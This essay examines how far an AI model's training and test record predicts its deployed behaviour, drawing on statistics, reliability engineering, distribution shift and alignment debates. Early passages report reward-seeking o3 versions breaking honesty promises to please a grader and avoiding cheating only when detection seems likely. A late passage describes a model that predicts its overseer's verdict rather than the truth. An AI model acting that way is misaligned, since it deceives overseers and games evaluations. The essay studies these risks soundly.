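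Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that ignored the grader would break the promise no more often after training on the first set of documents than after training on the second.

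| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second experiment used harmless preferences about coding style and averaged the results of 14 tests. Later versions again sided more with the grader, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed little during training. This suggests that the later versions had not just become more obedient to everyone.

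These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

Cheating is a different problem from reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points. It exploited its score without any concept of a grader. By contrast, a reward-seeking model that could cheat on a coding test may refrain because it expects the grader to notice, so its record shows no cheating.

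Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Variety gives a trick that works on only one kind of task fewer chances to earn a reward. In 1,000 training episodes on one kind of task, a trick for that task has 1,000 chances. If the episodes cover 100 kinds of task equally, a trick for one of them has only 10 chances, but working out what the grader rewards still has 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

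### How training differs from evolution

Even where the premises hold, training differs greatly from natural selection. Some differences make a model's record more informative than an animal's evolutionary history, and others make it less informative.

Natural selection keeps acting on animals wherever they live, but training usually stops before a model is used. If soot blackened the trees where brown beetles hide, birds would begin to eat the beetles, and darker ones would spread if any existed. A model that is no longer being trained can give the same wrong answer a billion times without changing. Its training record is therefore less informative about present conditions than an animal's evolutionary record. The difference is small for very recent changes. Selection has had little time to adapt humans to cars, for example, because a century is only about four human generations.

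We can know more about how an AI system was scored in training than about what evolution selected for. Nobody can look up exactly what our ancestors' survival depended on, and Fox concedes that error management theory has to infer adaptations from plausible pressures, without direct evidence of how they evolved. A developer can read the scoring program, see that it gives no credit for "I don't know", and trust the record less as a result. This advantage is smaller when the score comes from people's ratings, because nobody has written down the rule the raters follow.

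**How the changes come about.** Natural selection can only keep or discard variants that happen to arise. Roche and Sober remark that zebras have no machine guns to use against lions, however useful these would be. Luck also kills many animals with excellent faculties. Most training adjusts a model's parameters directly, by gradient descent. This fits the model to its score, including the score's flaws, far more closely than selection fits an animal to its surroundings. A good training record is therefore stronger evidence about performance on the training cases, but it may be weaker evidence about performance on new ones, because a large model can memorise the cases it was trained on.

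Roche and Sober illustrate that danger with 15 points on a graph. A curve with 15 adjustable parameters can pass through every point, while a straight line with an allowance for error has only three parameters and misses most of the points. The Akaike information criterion, a standard way to estimate how well a formula will predict new data, subtracts the number of adjustable parameters from a measure of fit. The line scores about −3.4, higher than the curve's −15, so the line should predict better. One cannot judge a modern network just by counting its parameters, since very large networks often do well on new cases.

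Evolution could not prepare anyone for supermarkets, but a developer can train a system for conditions it is likely to meet. A developer who expects to sell the X-ray program to field clinics can add blurred images to its training, which makes its record better evidence of how it will perform there. The benefit depends on how accurate the developer's forecast is. Højmark and colleagues also point out that adding more kinds of case may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on the new cases too.

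Animals of one species differ from each other, while every copy of a model has the same parameters. If 1,000 hospitals used 1,000 unrelated programs, each with a 1% chance of missing a new form of a disease, about ten hospitals would miss it. If they all used the same program, there would be a 99% chance that none would miss it and a 1% chance that all would. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so the record is equally informative about average performance. It is less informative about the worst case when every copy is the same, because even a million successful conversations test only one set of dispositions.

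In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how an agent can have a good record but poor prospects when all its copies share the same risk. In their example, the environment rewards copies for completing a task in 80% of generations and for obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. If every copy always chooses the task, each has an 80% chance of success in a given generation, but the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%. A line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then has only a 68% chance of success. Always choosing the task would still produce a perfect record in a test environment that rewarded only the task, even though the line would be certain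 to die out later in the mixed environment. The example assumes that copies either multiply or disappear, which is harsher than what happens to most software.

Most animals inherit little beyond their genes, whereas a language model learns from text by people who dealt with the world and often corrected each other. The model can therefore be right about things its developers never thought to score, and its good performance in training is more likely to extend to other questions that people have already written about. But the text also contains errors, and it may contain answers to the developers' test questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory alone. Human children also learn from other people, so in this respect language models differ much more from other animals than from humans.

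### Mismatch and the dispute about alignment

Two lessons from evolution still apply despite all these differences. First, a faculty that worked in old conditions can fail in new ones, which is called mismatch. Second, selection favours whatever went with success in the past, which may be only a proxy for truth. The two problems usually appear together, because a proxy does no harm until conditions change. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that played a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. They also describe a program meant to detect pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

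It would help to know in advance which proxy a model will pick up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features largely determined how the agents behaved there. If this holds for larger models, an assessor could look for the most salient feature that accompanied success in training and ask whether it will still accompany success in use.

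Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, disagree about how much evolution can teach us about trained models. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. In the ancestral environment, these tastes led to survival and children. Modern people have invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy the same tastes without aiding survival or producing children. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a system trained towards a target will not reliably pursue it once the system has new options. On this view, good behaviour in training is weak evidence about behaviour in very different conditions.

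Quintin Pope replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour does not survive. Pope argues that evolution shaped genes, which set up a brain that learns during a single lifetime. Ancient and modern people are therefore different learners with different experiences, rather than the same learners moved from one environment to another. A modern person likes ice cream after eating it and finding it rewarding, which is ordinary learning rather than a failure of old training in a new environment. Pope considers one person's learning over a lifetime the better comparison for training a model, and he concludes that the history of our species gives no evidence that a trained model will change its behaviour after release.

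Pope is right that the contraception example involves two processes, selection on genes and learning in a brain, and that a model's training has no clear counterpart to that division. But Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that selection also shaped what the brain finds rewarding, and that those rewards stopped having their original effect when conditions changed. The agent that ran past the coin is better evidence than either comparison. Researchers trained a single network, with one set of parameters, in one setting and tested it in another, so Pope's objection does not apply to it. The agent shows that a trained disposition can fail in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though one small agent cannot show how often larger models will. It also gives Pope some support, because it did much better when the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of its training levels.

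## What a clean record proves when use resembles training

The agent that ran past the coin failed because researchers had moved the coin. Suppose instead that every case in use comes from the same source as the training and test cases, and that each is an independent random draw. Real deployments often break this assumption, but it is the one most favourable to the retrospective norm. Under it, the two norms agree, and nobody needs to forecast the conditions of use. The developer still has to estimate R(d, P), where P is the shared mix of cases, from a finite record.

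### Success on the training cases

A program could memorize the label of every training scan and guess at random on any other scan. On a yes-or-no question, it would be right every time in training and about half the time in use, even if all the scans came from the same hospital. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training cases that new cases do not share.

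A neural network can score perfectly in training without having learned anything. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep network trained on white noise, which contains no pattern, will fit the training sample very well and then fail on new data.

The size of the danger depends on what statisticians call capacity, which is roughly how much the best-fitting rule changes when the data change slightly. Straight lines have low capacity, and curves with 15 adjustable parameters have high capacity. If developers choose from a family of rules with low capacity and have enough training cases, there is a mathematical guarantee that the training score is probably close to the accuracy on new cases. Deep networks usually come from families whose capacity is too high for any useful guarantee like this, so their developers need to test them on a separate sample.

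### Held-out tests

A held-out test provides that sample. The developer sets some cases aside, trains the model on the rest, and then counts how many of the reserved cases the model gets right. Reserving more cases gives a better estimate of accuracy but leaves fewer for training, which may make the model slightly worse.

The reserved cases had no influence on the model, so the test works like an opinion poll. Write r for the share of n held-out cases that the model gets right. By an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963,

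the probability that r differs from R(d, P) by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.02² = −8, and 2 × exp(−8) is about 0.0007, so the chance that the measured accuracy is off by two points or more is below 0.1%. This holds for any model, however large or opaque, and however many times people will use it. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many cases for the same bound.

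Grote and colleagues stress that such a guarantee applies only before anyone draws the sample. The sample the developer then draws may be one of the rare misleading ones, and the developer cannot tell this from the score alone.

The guarantee also fails if developers used the test to choose the model. Suppose a company writes 1,000 programs that all guess at random and tries each on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will typically get about 66 right, although its true accuracy is 50%. The strict rule is therefore to use a test set only once.

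A milder rule is enough if the company lists its candidates before it looks at any results. The chance that at least one of k scores is off by t or more is at most k times Hoeffding's bound. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, this limit is 67%, which is too high to be useful, but with about 18,600 cases it falls back below 0.1%. The calculation does not apply if a developer studies the model's mistakes, adjusts the model and runs the same test again, because the new candidate then depends on the test.

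### No failures in 10,000 trials

A buyer can learn very reliably from 10,000 held-out cases whether a model is right 90% or 95% of the time, but learning about rare failures is much harder.

Suppose the model gets all 10,000 right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (For n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n.) Hoeffding's bound at the same confidence is much looser, at about 136 in 10,000. But a model that fails 3 times in 10,000 will fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses.

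As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the 95% means that software with a failure rate worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To give a probability of that kind, the assessor needs a prior, which is a set of credences held before the test.

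A common choice in safety work, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Let θ be the success rate. After n successes in n trials, the assessor's belief about θ has the density (n + 1)θⁿ. The chance of m more successes in a row is the average of θᵐ under that density, which works out as

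(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so n successes give only about even odds of n more without a failure. After 10,000 clean trials, the chances are as follows.

| Further uses | Chance that none of them fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 10 million | 0.1% |

To be 99% confident of ten million uses without a failure, this assessor would need about 990 million clean trials.

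### Aircraft, reactors and the shortage of evidence

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement that equipment in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This limit is not excessively strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But an assessor with no prior belief about the software would need to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on a single computer, to have even odds of another billion hours without failure.

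An assessor who starts out with strong confidence needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that initial confidence. For example, an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially have believed this from the start.

Littlewood and Strigini went on to ask what could justify such a belief, and found every candidate too weak:

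- A development method may have a good history. But if ten earlier products all met the target, the chance that the next one will is only 11/12, or 92%.
- Separate teams can write several versions of a program, so that one covers for another. In experiments, however, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.
- A mathematical proof can contain mistakes, and it concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

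Combining these sources helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. On this view, better statistics would not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. One sensible response is to depend less on software. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and the plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms.

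In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the basic message still held, though they denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made far more simulated tests possible. With so many tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. If that program misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound doubles, but if it misses every failure of one kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

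Later work has also dealt with the choice of prior, which can matter a great deal. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that a model never fails. Ann spreads her remaining 90% evenly over all failure rates, while Ben puts all of his on a failure rate of one in 100,000. After the same 10,000 clean trials, Ann is 99.9% sure that the model never fails, and Ben is 11% sure.

In conservative Bayesian inference, a method for such cases, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The assessor then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, so the result will be closer to Ben's than Ann's. For very long use, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that the conservative estimate of the probability of failure-free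 operation shrinks to the probability that the software has no faults. That probability may be fairly high for a simple reactor shutdown program, but it is practically zero for a language model that will attempt any question in any language.

### A policy of failing once in 10N uses

Ben's failure rate also appears in a thought experiment about AI. *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed deliberately making training resemble use. People would answer a random sample of the questions the developer cares about, and a network trained on those answers would handle the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment that a network could still behave well on N training questions and cause a catastrophe afterwards, if it gave a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time.

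The chance that it passes all N tests is

(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ exp(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

The chance that it fails at least once in the next 10N uses is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 63%.

With 10,000 tests, the policy causes an average of one catastrophe per 100,000 uses, or 100 in ten million uses. The network does not have to recognise tests, so making them more realistic would not help. It does not need bad intentions either, because a harmless-looking fault triggered by one input in 100,000 would produce the same figures.

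A model that never fails is certain to pass all N tests, and one that follows this policy passes them all 90% of the time. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the model is the safe one by only 1.1. Cutting the policy's chance of passing to 5% would take 30N tests, and a policy that fails one-thirtieth as often would still pass all of those 90% of the time.

Christiano agreed that this kind of testing only bounds average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training must be handled some other way. But he still thought the proposal was progress, because without it a developer might not even get good behaviour on average. Both points seem right. The proposal solves the problem of unfamiliar questions but not that of rare disasters.

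### Average accuracy and the absence of catastrophe

A model that follows Kokotajlo's policy is 99.999% accurate if it makes no other mistakes. That is excellent for a program that sorts holiday photos but unacceptable for one that could poison a water supply. The two uses need different evidence. A random sample is enough to estimate average accuracy, but it will probably contain no examples of a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

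An overall score can also hide the difference between minor and disastrous failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that an average would obscure. But their separate safety score is also an average. It multiplies the rate of violations by their severity, from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that does something slightly wrong in 4% of tasks.

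A system's records may be too coarse to show whether it is reliable. Suppose the safety monitor in a self-driving car makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. It may have braked four times for no reason or missed four real dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log records only the number of failures, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

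Developers can search for inputs that cause disasters, but Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Developers can also forecast rare behaviour from small samples, but this has its own difficulties.

Developers can also add a safeguard, which divides the problem into parts that are easier to test. Suppose a model issues a disastrous request once in 10,000 uses, and a separate check misses one such request in 1,000. A disaster then happens once in ten million uses. Supporting that figure directly at 95% confidence would take about 30 million clean trials. Supporting the two parts separately, each at 95%, would take about 30,000 trials of the model and 3,000 of the check. But the 3,000 requests used to test the check must resemble the ones the model would really make, and those are rare.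 If developers invent the requests, the check may stop the invented ones and miss the real ones, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs.

### The operational profile

All these figures assume that the test cases occur in the same proportions as cases in use. Software engineers call the expected mix of tasks in use, with the frequency of each, the operational profile. It corresponds to P in R(d, P).

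*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. If θ is the model's success rate on a random task from that profile, and tasks are independent, its reliability over n tasks is θⁿ. A model with a 99% success rate has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, while a model with a 99.9% success rate has a 90% chance.

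The profile can matter more than the choice of model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of simple yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of questions from a harder school-level reading exam. If one question in ten comes from the exam, its success rate is about 87%. If nine in ten do, the rate is about 59%, and its chance of ten right answers in a row drops from 26% to 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets, so the same change would affect its users much less. The researchers had no data on what people really ask, so they based their default profile on the sizes of the test sets, which they admit is no substitute for records of actual use.

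Their definition also requires each task to start with no memory of earlier ones. A chatbot can meet this condition if the user opens a new conversation for every task, but an agent that works for hours usually can't. If it misreads a customer's account number in its third task and saves the wrong number in its notes, every later task that relies on those notes may fail too.

When failures cluster like this, θⁿ gives the wrong chance of a clean run. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that the chance of k successes in a row equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if the runs are independent. An agent that succeeds in 99% of tasks overall has a 37% chance of finishing 100 tasks cleanly if its failures are independent. If its failures instead all fall in one 100-task session out of every 100, the chance of a clean session is 99%, but the agent fails all 100 tasks in the bad one.

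Clustering also makes a clean record less informative. Salako and Zhao use a formula in which x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure leads straight to another. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If a system fails 1% of tests overall, and each failure has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another, it has an 89% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If its failures were independent and the overall rate were the same, that chance would be practically zero.

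More clean tests can even reduce an assessor's confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that failures are independent and happen once in 100,000 tasks. The assessor gives the other 10% to the possibility that a whole series of tests succeeds or fails together, with a 1% chance that it fails. After a million clean tests, the assessor should be almost certain of the second possibility, which has the higher failure rate, because independent failures would very probably have shown up by then. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this cannot happen if the assessor also gives some credence to the software being free of faults. That assumption again suits a small reactor program better than a language model.

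A safer method is to count each session as one trial, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest for future work. If an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without failure in 100 long sessions, the developer then has 100 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 sessions in 100. If the agent carries the same memory through all 100 sessions, the sessions are not independent either, and the developer may have little more than one trial.

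## What a record proves when the conditions change

The bound of about 3 failures in 10,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure holds only for cases from the same source as the tests. If people start using the model on other cases, the value of the record depends on what has changed and by how much.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A model's reliability can fall without any change in the model, because the inputs or the right answers to them can change in several ways:

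- New inputs, or covariate shift. The model meets cases that were rare or absent in training, though the right answer to any given case is the same as before. For example, a hospital buys a new make of scanner, and the X-ray program has to read images with a different contrast.
- New base rates. The right answers occur in different proportions. Vandenburgh points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that rarely reports it will nearly always be right. If an epidemic raises the share to 40%, a program that always answers "healthy" goes from 98% right to 60%.
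- A changed relation between input and answer, or posterior drift. A government raises its sales tax, and a chatbot's old answer to the same question becomes false.
- A change that the model's own use causes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a skin cancer program that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. If a clinic runs the program before a doctor has seen the patient, there are no marks.
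- Deliberate attack. Someone looks for inputs that the model gets wrong and sends them on purpose. If a spam filter misses one wording in 10,000, a spammer who finds that wording can send a million copies of it.

Authors name these changes differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, uses "subpopulation shift" for new base rates and "mechanism shift" for a change in how the cases with a given answer look. Real events also tend to combine several kinds of change. An epidemic changes the base rates, and it may also fill the wards with patients too ill to stand, whose X-rays look different.

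An assessor can often notice new inputs by looking at them. A new tax rate is harder to notice, because customers still ask the same question in the same words. The record is least useful under attack, because a success rate is an average over cases that came up by chance, while an attacker deliberately chooses cases where the system is likely to fail.

### A limit on the damage

If the inputs change but some single rule would still work in both settings, there is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for yes-or-no questions:

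error in deployment ≤ error in training + ½ × distance + λ.

The error in training is the model's error rate over the whole training distribution, which a held-out test can estimate. To find the distance, take any two rules that the training method could have produced, and compare how often they give different answers in training with how often they do so in deployment. Half the distance is the largest gap between those two frequencies for any pair of rules. To find λ, take the single rule with the smallest total error over the two settings and add its two error rates together. (When an assessor estimates the distance from samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error.)

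Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of training cases and half the distance is 0.10. Suppose also that the best single rule is wrong on 2% of cases in training and 3% in deployment, so λ is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The model's error in deployment is then at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.17.

1. In training, the model and the best single rule are each wrong on 2% of cases, so they disagree on at most 4%.
2. The change of inputs can raise their disagreement by at most 10 percentage points, so in deployment they disagree on at most 14%.
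3. The model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best single rule or where that rule is itself wrong, which happens in 3% of deployment cases. So the model is wrong on at most 17%.

The true figure could still be 2%. A company that can tolerate errors on 10% of cases therefore learns very little from this bound, because the system could either meet that limit or miss it.

An assessor can estimate the distance without knowing any right answers. Roughly, the assessor trains a second program to guess which setting each input came from. If the program does little better than chance, the settings are close. But the distance grows with the variety of rules that the training method can produce, which is huge for a large network. If one of those rules can tell the new hospital's images from the old ones every time, half the distance is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

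A developer might try to shrink the distance between training and deployment by training the model to ignore whatever differs between them. This can backfire when base rates change. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in training and 50% in deployment, and the model has learned to represent patients so that the mix looks the same in both settings. It will then report illness equally often in both, and however often that is, its two error rates must add up to at least 40%.

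### Why nobody can estimate λ from the inputs alone

Calculating λ requires the right answers to some deployment cases, because λ depends on how often a rule is wrong in deployment. Suppose the inputs in deployment are exactly like those in training, so the distance is zero. The right answers may be the same as before, or they may have reversed for 10% of the inputs. If they have reversed, any single rule is wrong about those inputs in either training or deployment, so λ is at least 0.10. The inputs are identical either way, so an assessor who sees only the inputs cannot tell whether the answers have reversed.

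*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound with one term for new inputs and another for the average change in the right answers. Separating the terms makes the difficulty easier to see, but calculating the second still requires knowing the new answers.

Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. This is reasonable in their example of a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user, since people mostly agree about what is spam. It would be a poor assumption for the tax chatbot. A sample of labelled deployment cases would help to test the assumption, but anyone with a large enough sample can count the model's errors on it and no longer needs the bound. The developer can also add such cases to the training data, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight them based on the distance between the settings and the number of cases from each.

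The bound is therefore most useful as a list of conditions. A good record carries over if the new inputs are close to the old ones, by a measure that depends on the model's family of rules, and if some rule in that family does well on both. The training record doesn't show whether either condition holds.

### A program that recognised where its pictures came from

Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers published many programs that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical one. They trained it on an existing collection of 408 images of Covid patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and on about 112,000 images without Covid from a single American hospital. The source of an image therefore perfectly predicted whether the patient had Covid. A network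 could do well by detecting disease in the lungs or by recognising the source, and testing it on held-out images from the same two sources would not show which it had done.

The program did very well on the held-out test, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. To find out what it had learned, the researchers altered some of the images. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between an image with Covid and one without, the program's estimate of the odds of Covid rose about a millionfold for the image without Covid and fell to less than 1/250 of its previous value for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised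 the estimated odds about 700-fold.

DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better in the new hospitals, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of Covid, so it was not due to Spanish patients who had the disease without visible signs.

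The researchers also trained a version entirely on images from the Valencia region, where the two groups of patients seemed much more alike. It too did well on images from that region and badly on images from elsewhere. They found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both collections, so part of the first version's success on the Spanish images may have come from shortcuts too. A test at one outside hospital can reveal only the shortcuts that fail there.

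### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the shortcut is the best rule for the training cases, so any well-trained model will learn it. The Covid program may have had both problems. If every Covid image in training showed signs of disease, looking for disease and recognising the image's source worked equally well, and the data didn't favour either rule. If some infected lungs looked normal, recognising the source gave the right answer where looking for disease did not, so training favoured the shortcut.

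Models trained in the same way should share a structural failure, but they can differ where the method is underspecified. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers usually publish instructions for making a model instead of the model itself, and that the same instructions can produce a range of models because training involves randomness. The team therefore made and examined hundreds of models.

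In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues measured how wide this range can be. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, fifty times on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers that set its initial parameters. They then tested all fifty trained networks on ordinary held-out pictures, on damaged pictures and on pictures of objects in unusual settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Spread between the 50 models (standard deviation) |
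|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much, and the ordinary scores barely predicted which model would do best on them. Any two models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the pictures of objects in unusual settings.

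Ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting numbers. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. A hundred versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, identified what a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs to very different degrees.

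The table also shows that bad luck with the random numbers explains little of the drop in scores. Pixelation lowered the average score by 56 points, while the typical difference between models was only 2.4, so most of the drop was common to all fifty. The training data might still have been compatible with a better rule that none of the fifty runs found, but the experiment can't show whether it was.

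### What later work has found

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a small example of underspecification. Models learned to classify 200,000 strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well: that the brackets are properly nested, as in "(())", or that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Strings such as "())(" satisfy only the second rule. On a test made up of such strings, a model that has learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that has learned the counting rule scores 0%, though their training records give no reason to expect either result.

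Language models seem to vary less from run to run than this might suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes, and found them highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of such runs differ. The predictions move apart partway through training, then come closer together again in larger models but not in the smallest. The runs also agree more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry most of the meaning.

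This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses a large model for ordinary text, and less so for someone who asks it about an obscure disease. But the largest model in *PolyPythias* has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and few developers can afford to train a leading model ten times to see how much the results vary. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the results are right, since the models may all have learned the same shortcut.

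If training runs vary in quality, a developer might do many and keep the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests this idea using the share of inputs for which one can prove that no tiny alteration would change the model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the runs that scored best on one set of test images also scored best on another, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For models that look for frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was weak, so the best run's score on the first set was mostly due to luck.

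Luck matters even more when a developer tries to remove a shortcut, because the cases that reveal one are rare. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rarest groups had only two examples in the set the researchers used to choose between corrected models. Scores on that set greatly overstated how well the models would do on new cases, and sometimes favored the wrong settings. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, so when many models are compared, the one with the best score may have been lucky.

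### Questions whose answers nobody can check

The Valencia images exposed the Covid program's weakness because somebody knew which of those patients had the disease. But nobody knows the answers to some questions, or will learn them in time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model to report honestly what it has inferred about things its questioners can't observe.

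One of their examples is a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as the right answers. Suppose the engineer is right about all 10,000 training programs, but 5% of the programs in deployment have a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. One model reports whether the code works and is skilled enough to always be right. Another predicts what the engineer would conclude.

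| What the model reports | Score in training | True answers in deployment | Score in deployment if the engineer marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code works | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| What the engineer would conclude | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The training record can't distinguish the two models, because both were certain to produce it. An assessor who thought them equally likely before training should still think so after 10,000 perfect answers, or ten million. If the engineer marks more answers after release, the scores will mislead the assessor, because the truthful model will get the lower score.

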